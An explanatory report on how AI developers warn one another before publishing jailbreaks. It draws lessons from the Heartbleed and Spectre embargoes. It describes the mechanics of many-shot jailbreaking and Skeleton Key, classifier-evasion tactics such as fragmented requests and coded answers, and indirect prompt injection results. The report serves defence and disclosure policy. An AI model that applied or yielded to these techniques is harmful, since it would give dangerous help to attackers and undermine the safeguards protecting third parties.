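# Warning Other AI Developers Before Publishing an Attack That Affects Their Models

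## What advance notice between AI developers involves

Advance notice is a private warning that the finder of a flaw gives to an affected party before publishing. Software companies have exchanged such warnings for decades. More recently, developers of AI chat models took up the practice because some attacks on one company's model also work on its competitors' models. Their warnings usually concern a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce output its safeguards are meant to prevent, such as help with a weapon or a cyberattack.

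When a laboratory's testers find a jailbreak that works on both their own model and rival models, the laboratory can repair its own model privately, but it has to decide which other developers to tell, how early, and how much of the method to publish afterwards. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, faced this choice in 2024 with many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that fills a long prompt with invented examples of a model complying with harmful requests. If the laboratory tells no one, its rivals remain exposed to anyone else who finds the attack, but if it publishes immediately, everyone learns the method. Warning a few companies first is a compromise, since any of them can leak the attack and the companies that weren't warned learn of it at the same time as attackers.

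A laboratory has reason to care about its competitors' security because a malicious user needs only one weak model. In July 2026, Timm, Struppek and colleagues tested four leading models for the research organisation FAR.AI (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). They estimated that finding a broadly effective jailbreak by random search cost an average of about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found no such jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If only the stronger models get a fix, the attacker can move to a weaker one and still cause harm.

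### How developers protect a chat model

The first layer is refusal training. Developers take a model that has learned to continue text, fine-tune it on examples of refusals, and reward it for answers that human or AI raters prefer. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) describes practice among the large developers that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. It acknowledges that such training changes surface behaviour but leaves the underlying capability in place, so the model could still write the dangerous answer. An attacker can therefore jailbreak this layer by rewording the request, breaking it into steps or setting it in an unfamiliar context.

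Developers also use safety classifiers, separate models that screen inputs or outputs and block harmful ones, so an attacker has to get both the request and the answer past them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how testers beat an earlier Anthropic system that read prompts and answers separately. Some scattered the request in harmless-looking fragments for the model to reassemble. Others had the model answer in coded language that meant little without the prompt. Anthropic's replacement reads each answer together with its prompt. Testers found 2 serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries against the new design, roughly half the rate for the old one, where they found 13 in 695,000.

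The last layer, account monitoring, targets people instead of prompts. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes investigations into patterns of violations, which can lead to action against an account. A jailbreak does not disable this monitoring, but a reliable one needs few attempts and so leaves little evidence, and a ban at one company does not apply at others. OpenAI used the same three layers for GPT-5, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025).

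All of this assumes that the developer runs the model. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run a copy outside the developer's control. Whoever runs the copy decides whether to attach a classifier, and the developer has no account to suspend. Copies keep the model's refusal training, but the Frontier Model Forum notes that further training on a few dozen harmful examples can undo it.

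Jailbreaks also differ in how much they unlock. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) separates minor jailbreaks, which obtain output that is very unlikely to do harm, from narrow ones, which unlock a specific harmful behaviour. The worst kind is the universal jailbreak, a reusable technique that defeats a model's safeguards across many kinds of harmful request. Researchers measure a jailbreak's reach by its attack success rate, the share of test requests for which it obtains the forbidden output, but they set different thresholds for calling it universal. Timm and colleagues require a rate above 75 per cent in at least one domain, such as chemical weapons, while Cunningham and colleagues require success on a majority of the target questions in a domain. Two companies can therefore disagree in good faith about whether the same report describes an emergency.

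### Why one attack works on several companies' models

A transferable attack works, with little or no change, on models from more than one developer. A universal jailbreak works for many kinds of request, but perhaps only on a single model. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) provide the best direct evidence on transfer in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. They ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts against 20 open-weight models and took ten answers to each. To measure how similar two models are, they used 10,000 ordinary prompts, none of them harmful. For each prompt, they listed the 100 others that a model represents most similarly in its internal activations. They then divided the number of these pairings that the two models share by the number that appear in either model.

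The more alike two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one tended to predict its success on the other, and no very similar pair showed weak transfer. The researchers also trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless questions, and jailbreaks built on the imitator then worked better on the original. This is good evidence that similarity causes transfer.

Training data looks like the obvious source of similarity, since developers draw on much of the same public text. The evidence for that is weaker than one might expect. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, compared 150 small models built from 25 different collections of training data. For every pair they correlated how often each of some 3,200 jailbreak prompts got through:

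| What the two models share | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pre-training run | 0.984 |
| The same data, but separate runs | 0.811 |
| Neither the data nor the run | 0.779 |

Shared data therefore explains little about which prompts work. The models in the bottom row still shared their architecture and safety training, which may explain their level of agreement. More relevant to deciding whom to warn, the tenth of prompts that worked best on one model worked about 92 per cent as often on a model with different data and a different pre-training run. However, the single best attack template stayed the best in only 27 per cent of model pairs when the pre-training run changed. If commercial models behave like these much smaller ones, a developer that receives a warning should test variants of the attack as well as the finder's favourite prompt.

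Shared training methods may also explain why one attack can work on several developers' models. Every developer trains its models to follow instructions, and an attacker can exploit that. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which attackers hid instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several model families. The organisers think this points to basic weaknesses in how models follow instructions. Participants could adapt what had worked on one model before trying it on the next, so the results may overstate how easily attacks transfer without changes.

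The attacks that are hardest to fix exploit an ability that customers want. Chat models can pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt, and in many-shot jailbreaking an attacker supplies many examples in which the assistant complies with harmful requests. Removing the weakness would damage that ability to learn from examples. Anthropic's draft severity scale for jailbreaks allows a higher rating where an attack exploits a fundamental capability that will take a long time to patch. A classifier can still catch the harmful output, and *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) lists many-shot jailbreaking among the attacks that output screening mitigates.

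An attack's mechanism usually carries over better than its exact wording. Timm and colleagues rebuilt most of their published jailbreaks instead of copying them, because they expected developers to have patched the exact prompts. If a warning contains one sample prompt and no explanation, the developer who receives it may block little more than that prompt.

### How software companies disclose a flaw

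Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is the software practice of reporting a flaw privately, allowing time for a fix, then publishing. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, from a long-standing coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, describes a process that runs roughly as follows:

1. The finder reports the flaw to the product's developer, or to a coordinator.
2. The developer confirms that the flaw is real and ranks it against other work.
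3. The finder, the developer or the coordinator warns others whose products have the same flaw. Those warned normally accept an embargo, an agreement to keep the flaw secret until a set date.
4. Each developer prepares and tests a fix.
5. The parties publish, and whoever runs the product installs the fix.

The fix window is the time between advance notice and publication. Many people who find software flaws set a default deadline and publish when it passes, whether or not the flaw is fixed. Events can also cut the window short. CERT/CC warns that leaks become more likely with every added party and every added week, and it treats signs of active exploitation as a strong reason to speed up. Someone outside the embargo can also find the same flaw independently, which is called rediscovery, and secrecy among the people already warned can't prevent that.

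The roles carry over to AI with some changes.

| Role | Software | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Finder | Discovers the flaw, and usually reports it | The same, but sometimes a rival developer |
| Developer | Writes the patch | Trains the model and often runs it too |
| Coordinator | Passes a report to all affected companies and arranges the publication date | The same, where the finder involves one |
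| Cloud host | Runs the software for customers and installs patches | Offers other companies' models, and may develop its own |
| User | Installs the patch on their own machine | Has nothing to install, and may be the attacker |

A developer that warns a cloud host may also be warning a competitor. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Claude to their customers, and all three also build models.

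The weakest step in AI is telling the other affected companies. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that recipients do not pass reports on by default. Someone who finds a flaw and wants every affected company to know must therefore report it to each one, on forms that range from 7 to 53 fields. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, observe that researchers often tell one developer and ignore the other affected firms. They propose a central body to route reports to developers, hosting services, app makers and government agencies. Part of this system now exists as a web form, also called FLARE-AI, that lets a reporter reach several recipients at once, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. One of those recipients,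 CERT/CC, can arrange disclosure among the affected companies.

### Where a jailbreak differs from a software bug

Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee argued in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) that machine-learning flaws need their own disclosure process. Four differences affect advance notice.

Confirming a reported jailbreak takes longer than confirming a typical software bug, which reproduces every time the same input is run on the same version. A chat model samples its answers, so a jailbreak may work on six tries out of ten. Angell and colleagues point out that some versions of GPT-4 gave varying answers even at the setting that should remove randomness. A developer that tries a reported prompt once and sees a refusal has learned very little. For this reason, Longpre and Appel want reports to state how often the bad output appears.

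A fix for a jailbreak is also usually incomplete, because there are no faulty lines of code for a patch to remove. Anthropic considers it "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust, and says software flaws are in general easier to find and patch. Developers can make an attack rarer and harder to carry out, but their defences also affect legitimate users. Anthropic's first classifiers built for this purpose refused 0.38 per cent of production traffic and added 23 per cent to computing costs, which limited their use. The successor that Cunningham and colleagues describe flagged 0.05 per cent of traffic. In a jailbreak disclosure, "fixed" therefore means that the attack succeeds less often, and a careful report gives the success rate.

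A company that serves its own model can protect all its users with one change, although models on outside cloud platforms may need separate work. Ordinary software is harder to fix because its developer depends on thousands of customers to apply a patch. Open-weight models are much harder still to fix, because a developer can release a safer version but cannot make anyone delete the old one.

The usual case for publishing a software vulnerability is weaker for a jailbreak of a hosted chat model. Software users need the announcement because they have to act on it, but users of a hosted model have nothing to do. CERT/CC also cautions that telling the public about a problem without a remedy can favour the adversary. The case for publishing a jailbreak has to rest instead on helping researchers build defences, reaching developers the finder missed, and letting outsiders check whether companies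 fixed the problems reported to them.

A jailbreak also harms different people than a software bug does. A software bug mostly endangers whoever runs the software, so customers have a motive to demand a patch. With a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, and the victims are third parties who may never have used the model and so can't protect themselves by switching to a safer product. Hidden instructions in an email are an exception because they harm the agent's own user, which makes them more like an ordinary security bug.

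### Four questions for every case

Whether notice was equal depends on who received the warning, when, and in how much detail. Recipients can get equal notice without getting identical material. For example, Dziemian and colleagues gave each partner laboratory the attack data for its own models and for open-weight ones, and gave the full set to British and American government institutes. Developers outside such a group get no advance notice.

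An embargo can fail because someone leaks the attack or because someone else discovers it independently. Telling fewer people about the attack makes a leak less likely, but it doesn't make independent discovery less likely.

The attack may stop working on a hosted model once its developer adds a new classifier, but it may still work occasionally on another model after a partial fix, and developers may be unable to fix copies that people have already downloaded.

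The time between notice and publication has to be long enough for the slowest recipient to confirm the attack, train a defence and check that the defence does not block ordinary users. But each extra week also gives people outside the embargo more time to find the same attack.

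## How the Heartbleed and Spectre embargoes failed

Software companies have twice tried to keep a very widespread flaw secret until a set date, but both times it became public early. Heartbleed, a bug in a free encryption library, became public on 7 April 2014, two days early. Meltdown and Spectre, a pair of flaws in computer processors, became public on 3 January 2018, six days early. Most of the Linux makers who heard about Heartbleed in advance had less than a day to prepare, whereas the chip makers had known about Meltdown and Spectre for about six months.

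### Heartbleed, March to April 2014

Many web servers use the OpenSSL library to encrypt their connections. Its heartbeat feature lets a computer check that the machine at the other end is still there. The computer sends a short message and states its length, and the other machine sends the message back. The flawed version of OpenSSL did not check the stated length. An attacker could send a few bytes, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and receive whatever lay next to the message in the server's memory, including passwords or the server's private encryption keys. Adding one check on the length fixed the flaw. Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues estimated in *The Matter of Heartbleed* that 24 to 55 per cent of the encrypted sites among the million most popular were vulnerable at first.

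The dates below follow their timeline. Google has never said exactly which day it discovered the bug, but logs show that it had a patch on 21 March, according to the Illawarra Mercury.

| Date in 2014 | Event |
|---|---|
| By 21 March | Neel Mehta of Google finds the flaw, and Google patches its own servers |
| 31 March | Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, patches after a private warning |
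| 1 April | Google tells the OpenSSL team |
| 2 April | Codenomicon, a Finnish security firm, finds the same flaw independently |
| 3 April | Codenomicon tells Finland's National Cyber Security Centre |
| 4 April | Akamai, another company that carries web traffic, patches after a private warning |
| 6–7 April | Word reaches Red Hat and several other makers of Linux systems, with publication planned for 9 April |
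| 7 April | The Finnish centre reports Codenomicon's discovery to OpenSSL, which publishes the fix within hours |
| 8 April | Potential attackers are scanning for vulnerable servers within 22 hours of publication |

Facebook also knew about Heartbleed in advance. Amazon's cloud business, Yahoo, Twitter, Cisco and Australia's national response team learned of it when the public did. A day after publication, a researcher scanned 10,000 popular sites and found 630 still vulnerable, including Yahoo.

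Nobody has publicly established who warned Cloudflare. Kurt Seifried of Red Hat wrote that, as he understood it, Cloudflare had credited Codenomicon and the Finnish centre (Seifried 2014, *OpenSSL 1.0.1 TLS/DTLS hearbeat information disclosure CVE-2014-0160*). But Cloudflare patched two days before Codenomicon found the flaw, so the Mercury's suggestion that the warning came from a contact at Google fits the dates better. The source told Cloudflare very little. Cloudflare later wrote that it had known neither the bug's name nor that it was one of the few companies to hear early. It had rebuilt OpenSSL without the heartbeat feature.

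The warning to Linux distributors was easy to miss. Red Hat wrote to a shared mailing list early on 7 April, gave no details and offered to send them on request. A Debian developer admitted on the Openwall (2014) mailing list that his team had not replied in time. He thought two days' notice would have been tight but workable if the embargo had held.

The Heartbleed embargo failed because a second group found the same flaw. When OpenSSL received the second report, it apparently concluded that if two groups had found the flaw within weeks of each other, attackers might have found it too. Seifried gave this as his understanding and allowed for other factors, and the Mercury gives the same reason. Jussi Eronen of the Finnish centre thought OpenSSL was wrong to go public then. He argued that more websites would have patched before publication if OpenSSL had kept quiet, though he accepted that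 a longer period of private warnings would have made leaks more likely.

Later evidence tends to support Eronen. Durumeric and colleagues searched traffic recorded at four sites and found no attempts to exploit Heartbleed before publication, but attempts from almost 700 sources afterwards. Four sites are too few to rule out a careful attacker, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had reported a possible attack from the previous November. OpenSSL had to decide within hours, without this data.

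### Meltdown and Spectre, June 2017 to January 2018

Modern processors save time by predicting which instructions will come next and running them early, a technique called speculative execution. When the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the result but leaves traces in its fast memory. Meltdown and Spectre let a malicious program use these traces to work out data it has no permission to read. Defending against them required work by chip makers, operating system makers and cloud companies, so more and more people were bound to learn of the flaws.

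| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2017 | Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' products, tells Intel, AMD and ARM |
| June 2017 onwards | The chip makers tell Amazon, Microsoft and Apple, and the companies settle on 9 January 2018 for publication |
| Late December 2017 | An AMD engineer refers in a public discussion to how the company's chips handle "speculative references" |
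| 2 January 2018 | The Register, a technology news site, breaks the story |
| 3 January 2018 | The companies publish, and the US government's response team learns of the flaws |

Project Zero first gave the chip makers a 90-day deadline, according to Alphabet's letter to Congress (MacRumors, 2018). It then extended the deadline considerably because the flaws and their fixes were complex, according to the companies' letters (SecurityWeek).

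Intel told Congress that it had informed only companies that could help it improve users' security, according to Silicon Republic's *Intel explains Meltdown and Spectre strategy to US authorities*. That rule excludes companies that only have to install the fix. Nextgov's *House panel probes Meltdown, Spectre embargo* (2018) reported that lawmakers asked why the embargo had left out health care organisations, manufacturers and energy companies. Intel had also told some customers, including Chinese technology firms, before it told the US government, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Digital Trends' *Intel warned Chinese tech firms of security flaws before telling U.S. government*.

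None of the companies warned US-CERT, the government's computer emergency team, or CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon. Intel had planned to tell both on 9 January, SC Magazine reported, so they would have had no useful advance warning even if the embargo had held.

The secret came out partly through the repair work. Linux developers write and review their code in public, and in late 2017 they were making a large change to separate the memory of the operating system's core from ordinary programs. Anyone who followed the project could see the change and ask why it was so urgent. The AMD engineer's comment then pointed towards speculative execution. Microsoft told Congress, citing one report, that a working demonstration of the attack appeared a week later. The timing suggests that the comment helped, but doesn't prove it. CyberScoop attributes the final rush to a tweet that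 drew wide attention and left the companies little choice but to publish.

Amazon said on 3 January that all but a small single-digit percentage of its main cloud service was already protected. Fortune (2018) reported that US-CERT, which had only just heard about the flaws, suggested replacing the affected processors, which industry experts dismissed as unfeasible.

### Some firms get a head start

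The two cases show four ways an embargo can fail, and each can be checked against what AI developers have done. The main industry guidance on the subject is *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020), which FIRST, an international forum of security response teams, wrote with a US government agency. The guidelines cite Heartbleed as an example of what can go wrong.

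Unequal notice is the most obvious failure. Google had a patch for Heartbleed at least eleven days before it told OpenSSL. Some security experts called this selfish. Others replied that Google had a duty to protect its own users first, and that eleven days mattered little for a bug that had existed for two years. That defence is reasonable for Google's patching of its own systems, but it doesn't cover giving other companies early notice. By OpenSSL's account, Google told some infrastructure companies before it told OpenSSL, the only team that could issue a fix for everyone.

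FIRST wants companies to know in advance which "peer vendors", meaning firms that make similar products or build on the same component, are likely to share a flaw. It also wants them to set up contacts with those firms before an emergency and cooperate to protect shared customers. If a finder has told only one company, that company can pass the report to a coordinator. FIRST acknowledges in its guidelines that a company may withhold information from its peers to gain a competitive advantage, but it does not require that all peers be told at the same time.

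Telling one firm at a time can leave a flaw open for years. FIRST describes a web server flaw called httpoxy, which someone found in 2001 and others rediscovered many times. Nobody investigated it across all the affected products until 2016, when an exploit was already circulating.

An AI lab that finds a jailbreak in its own model is in Google's position. It will naturally fix its own model first, so the date of that fix matters as much as the date it tells its rivals.

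### Each extra recipient can leak

Patrick Gray, a security analyst who defended Google's conduct, told the Mercury that groups which receive advance warnings "always leak like sieves". The two cases only partly support him. Word of Heartbleed did spread privately. Akamai said that someone in the OpenSSL community had told it, though OpenSSL's core team denied doing so. But those private tips led to patches, and an independent discovery ended the embargo. With Meltdown and Spectre, the AMD comment came from a company that knew the secret, but it looks more like a slip than a deliberate leak. Warning more groups increases the number of engineers who could make such a slip.

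FIRST recommends encrypted communication, limits on who can see the details, and vetted mailing lists set up in advance. Groups that share warnings can expel a member that leaks. Companies should also keep logs that can trace a leak to its source, since the threat of expulsion is weak if nobody can identify the leaker. If the news gets out, the affected companies should prioritize the fix and issue interim advice to users.

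FIRST's advice on rediscovery is open to interpretation. It recommends a reasonable embargo unless there is clear evidence that the flaw is already public or that attackers are using it. The second private report that OpenSSL received was not evidence of either, so a strict reading would have favoured keeping the Heartbleed embargo for the remaining two days.

Fewer people may need to know about a jailbreak, because a company that serves its own model can often fix it without involving chip makers or operating system developers. If an AI embargo broke when only a few companies knew about the attack, that would suggest rediscovery is a bigger danger than leaks.

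### The fix can reveal the flaw

People can often find a flaw in a program by comparing the old version with the fixed one. This is easy with open-source projects like Linux, where the changes are visible before the fix reaches users. FIRST warns that one company's published fix can expose the same flaw in other companies' products, which is a reason for affected companies to release their fixes together. But FIRST offers no way to hide a fix that volunteers have to review in public.

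A visible fix doesn't reliably warn the companies that need it, either. FIRST gives the example of a weakness in the internet's address system. One program had a defence against it in 1999, but many others lacked that defence until 2008, when someone demonstrated a practical attack.

Developers of hosted chat models have an advantage here because they can change a safety classifier without publishing it, but they can't hide its effects. An attacker who sees one kind of prompt stop working on one company's model has a hint about what to try on the others. Fixes to open-weight models reveal more, since anyone can download the new version and compare it with the old one. FIRST also notes that an incomplete fix can lead attackers to closely related flaws. This is a particular problem for jailbreaks because most fixes for them are incomplete.

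### Companies outside the circle cannot prepare

Organisations outside the embargo could not start preparing until the day of publication. All but five of the 100 most popular websites had patched Heartbleed within 24 hours, but two days after publication 11 per cent of encrypted sites in the top million were still vulnerable. Durumeric and colleagues blame part of the delay on the hasty disclosure, in which several operating system makers received no warning.

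FIRST proposes a limited public notice before the full one. The finder or developer names the affected product, the worst that could happen and the date when details will follow, but leaves out the type of flaw and any code. OpenSSL did this two years after Heartbleed. On 28 April 2016, it announced that a release on 3 May would fix several serious flaws, which gave users five days to find their affected machines and have staff ready. Eronen had said in 2014 that it would have helped to tell companies that something major was coming on 7 April. FIRST describes such notices as common when many companies are affected and secrecy is hard to keep.

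Warning developers without revealing the attack would be harder for a jailbreak. An attacker who hears of "a serious flaw in OpenSSL" still has a very large program to search, but a notice that an attack depends on very long prompts would give away much of many-shot jailbreaking. A vaguer notice might be safe, but it would leave other developers with little to act on. Cloudflare could protect its customers while knowing almost nothing about the flaw, because it could remove a feature they did not need. A developer can't remove a chat model's ability to learn from examples in the same way, so it needs enough detail to build a narrower defence.

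## Two briefings by developers in 2024, on many-shot jailbreaking and Skeleton Key

In 2024, Anthropic and Microsoft each warned other developers about a jailbreak before publishing it. Anthropic announced many-shot jailbreaking on 2 April, and Microsoft published Skeleton Key on 26 June. Both attacks worked on several developers' models, and both companies added some protection to their own products before publishing. Neither company named the developers it had warned or said how long those developers had to fix their models before publication, so outsiders can judge the attacks much better than the warnings.

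### A prompt full of invented answers

A chat model's context window is the amount of text it can take in at once. At the start of 2023, a window held about 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the length of a long essay. A year later, some held a million or more. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) describes an attack that exploits these larger windows. The attacker writes a long series of exchanges in which an assistant complies with a user's harmful requests, adds the real request at the end, and sends everything as a single prompt. A model with safety training still refuses after a handful of invented exchanges, but after a few hundred it tends to continue the pattern and answer.

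Anil, Durmus and colleagues tested prompts containing up to 256 invented exchanges, mostly on Claude 2.0, in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, the paper behind Anthropic's post. They generated the exchanges with a model that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests, and they note that an open-source model could do the same. But the basic attack required API access to the target model, because consumer apps such as ChatGPT and Claude.ai did not let users insert invented turns into a conversation.

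The table gives the percentage of requests for which Claude 2.0 produced a harmful answer.

| Invented exchanges | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 32 | 3.9 | 18.4 | 8.2 | 11.7 |
| 128 | 28.9 | 51.2 | 64.5 | 39.8 |
| 205 | 39.1 | 72.7 | 67.6 | 57.4 |

The rates were still rising when the prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens. Some members of the team also repeated the experiment with separate code on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. With 128 exchanges, the attack had a success rate of 31 per cent on Claude 2.0. The best of the comparable attacks that HarmBench's creators had tried on that model had a rate of 2 per cent.

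The evidence on other developers' models is narrower. The researchers gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B yes-or-no questions that test for psychopathic traits. With enough exchanges, every model gave the harmful answer almost every time. But a one-word answer is much easier to obtain than instructions for a weapon, so rival developers couldn't tell from these results how exposed they were to serious misuse. The researchers cite Google's Gemini 1.5 as their example of a very long context window, but they left out Google's models because those models did not provide the probability readings the method needed.

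Developers could not rely on recognising the format to block the attack, because the attack still worked when the researchers swapped the user and assistant labels, translated them, or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer". The invented exchanges did not have to match the topic of the real request, as long as they covered a wide range of topics. An attacker who wants dangerous information therefore doesn't need to have any of it already.

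### Why refusal training only delays the attack

The attack improves with length along a predictable curve, a power law:

−E[log P(harmful answer | n exchanges)] = C · n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of invented exchanges, and P is the probability that the model gives a particular harmful answer after reading them. The researchers take the logarithm of that probability, average it over many questions (the E) and reverse the sign. This value is zero when the harmful answer is certain and grows as the answer becomes less likely, so a falling curve means a more effective attack. C sets how high the curve starts, and the exponent α sets how quickly it falls as the attacker adds exchanges. The curve falls toward K as n becomes very large. If K is zero, the curve is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, where C determines the intercept and α the slope.

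Ordinary safety training raised the intercept but did not reduce α. Anil and colleagues then trained models specifically to give harmless replies to many-shot prompts, first with example answers and then with reinforcement learning, and got the same result.

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate why this matters. Suppose that K is zero, α is 0.5 and each exchange takes 250 tokens. For a one-word harmful answer, C is 8 before fine-tuning and 16 afterwards. The last two columns give the typical probability of that answer when the attacker fills the whole window.

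| Context window (tokens) | Exchanges that fit | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 16 | 14% | 2% |
| 16,000 | 64 | 37% | 14% |
| 64,000 | 256 | 61% | 37% |
| 1,000,000 | 4,000 | 88% | 78% |

Fine-tuning appears to work well with the shortest window but makes little difference with a million tokens. The fine-tuned model with a 64,000-token window is exactly as exposed as the original model was with 16,000 tokens. When K is zero, doubling C multiplies the number of exchanges the attacker needs by 2 to the power 1/α, which is four in this example. Halving α would help far more, though none of the training methods in the paper did so. With C still at 8, the attacker would then need 4,096 exchanges to reach 37 per cent instead of 64, and 4,096 is slightly more than the million-token window can hold.

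Larger models are harder to protect in this way. Anil and colleagues compared models of several sizes from the Claude 2.0 family and found that the larger ones tended to have a higher α. If α were 1 in the example above, doubling C would only double the number of exchanges needed.

The researchers acknowledge that a developer whose model has a short context window might accept the delay. But they found that an attacker can lower the intercept by adding another known jailbreak to every exchange, which undoes some of the effect of fine-tuning without making the prompt much longer. Their evidence against fine-tuning is incomplete because the targeted training used prompts with at most ten exchanges and the tests went up to 30, so a different training method or much longer examples might still work.

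### Defences that change the prompt

Anthropic had more success by changing the prompt before the model read it, which in one case cut the attack success rate from 61 to 2 per cent. Anthropic's post lists this defence among methods that classify and modify prompts, but the version in the paper has no classifier. Anil and colleagues put warnings before and after the user's text, telling Claude 2.0 that the question might be a trick and that it was free to refuse. They also tried putting 20 examples of refusals in front of the prompt, but that only reduced the rate to 54 per cent.

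These results are promising, but the researchers did not measure how often the warnings made the model refuse legitimate requests. They also report no test against an attacker who knows about the warnings and writes the invented exchanges to counter them. Anthropic said it was still studying the effect on usefulness, including for its newer Claude 3 models.

Panickssery, who had worked on the original paper, later found better combinations of defenses with Ackerman. Their *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) combined fine-tuning with methods that clean up the input. Each measure helped somewhat alone, and together they made the attack much less effective while the model could still converse normally and learn from harmless examples. This is evidence against the worry that any real fix would have to damage the model's ability to learn from examples.

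Filters that look for harmful exchanges may still miss some attacks. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025) found that long prompts could weaken a model's safeguards even when the instructions or examples in them were harmless. It concluded that existing defences may be inadequate for long contexts and that developers need defences designed for them.

SafeEnd, the defence in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026), inserts a single example of a refusal into the prompt. This adds the same number of tokens however many exchanges the attacker uses, so it takes little compute. But the prompts in the paper's tests averaged between about 1,600 and 5,300 tokens, compared with almost 70,000 in Anthropic's longest tests. The results may not carry over to the longest attacks, which still worked after fine-tuning.

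### What Anthropic told other developers

Anthropic wrote in its April post that it had briefed other AI developers in advance and had confidentially shared the details with many researchers in academia and at competing companies. The version of the paper published later in 2024 at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, adds that Anthropic held a "responsible disclosure meeting" with many language model providers after discovering how well the attack worked. Anil and colleagues' April version does not mention this meeting in its discussion of the paper's impact.

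Anthropic presented both the attack and its findings on defences at the meeting. The findings on defences were probably the most useful part for recipients, because a developer who heard only about the attack might have spent all the time available for a fix on fine-tuning, which Anthropic had already found to be inadequate.

Anthropic left out most of what an outsider would need to judge the briefing. Neither the post nor the paper names the recipients or gives the date. OpenAI, Meta and Mistral were likely recipients because the researchers had tested their models, as was Google because of its long context windows, but Anthropic did not confirm that any of them attended. It also did not say whether the academics heard at the same time as the companies, whether anyone agreed to an embargo, or what the recipients changed. It reported mitigations only on its own systems and said it was working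 on more.

### Do Anthropic's reasons for publishing hold up?

Anthropic gave four reasons for publishing the attack. It hoped wider awareness would speed up a fix. It wanted to encourage a culture in which developers and researchers share exploits openly. It thought someone else would soon find the attack, and it judged that the models of the time could not yet cause catastrophic harm.

Publication led to more work on defences, but slowly. Ackerman and Panickssery's paper came out a year after Anthropic's post, and SafeEnd two years after. Other researchers used the published work to improve the attack. *PANDAS*, a paper from the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, presents a way to make the invented exchanges more effective. The companies at Anthropic's meeting already had what they needed to start on a fix. Publication mattered more for developers who weren't there, such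 as small companies that build on open-weight models, because they may have had no other way to find out.

The hope for a culture of sharing supports the private briefing more than publication, because developers can exchange attacks without telling the public. Frontier Model Forum members have done this since 2025 through a standing channel. But the briefing did make publication more urgent, since Anthropic had already told many people and any of them could have leaked the attack. It is hard to tell whether Anthropic's example influenced anyone. Microsoft warned other companies about its own discoveries in 2024, but its researchers had been testing rival models since Christmas 2023 and may have warned those companies anyway.

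The risk of rediscovery is the most convincing of the four reasons. In 2023, two research groups described jailbreaks that used a few invented examples. Around the time of Anthropic's work, other researchers were studying how models learn from very large numbers of harmless examples. Anyone who followed both lines of research could have combined them. Two groups had found Heartbleed independently, and many-shot jailbreaking was much easier to find. The risk of rediscovery is a good reason to keep the fix window short, but it does not show that Anthropic chose the right date, because nobody outside the briefing knows how long the recipients had.

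Anthropic's judgement about catastrophic risk was reasonable in April 2024, but it becomes weaker as models improve. Anil and colleagues also thought the benefits of disclosure outweighed the risks for the time being, partly because few organisations were using models in high-stakes settings. Anyone can try a published attack on later models, and the paper's results suggest that larger models are more vulnerable. So the argument depends on defences improving before models become dangerous. A developer could not use it to justify publishing a new attack on a model that can already help someone build a biological weapon.

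### Skeleton Key, April to June 2024

Skeleton Key needs only a short conversation. The attacker asks the model to keep its safety guidelines but add a rule that it should answer every request, putting a warning on harmful material instead of refusing. Some models adopted the rule only after the attacker claimed that the conversation was part of legitimate research. Once a model had adopted it, the attacker could ask for forbidden material directly.

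Microsoft's *Mitigating Skeleton Key, a new type of generative AI jailbreak technique* lists seven models on which the attack worked in April and May 2024:

| Developer | Model |
|---|---|
| Meta | Llama 3 70B Instruct |
| Google | Gemini Pro |
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o |
| Mistral | Mistral Large |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus |
| Cohere | Command R Plus |

Microsoft tested requests on subjects including explosives, bioweapons, self-harm, racism and drugs, and reported that all seven models complied fully. That makes Skeleton Key both a universal jailbreak and a transferable attack. OpenAI's older GPT-4 resisted unless the attacker put the request in the system message, which holds standing instructions that most applications don't let users edit. Microsoft published no attack success rates, so its results can't be compared directly with Anthropic's percentages.

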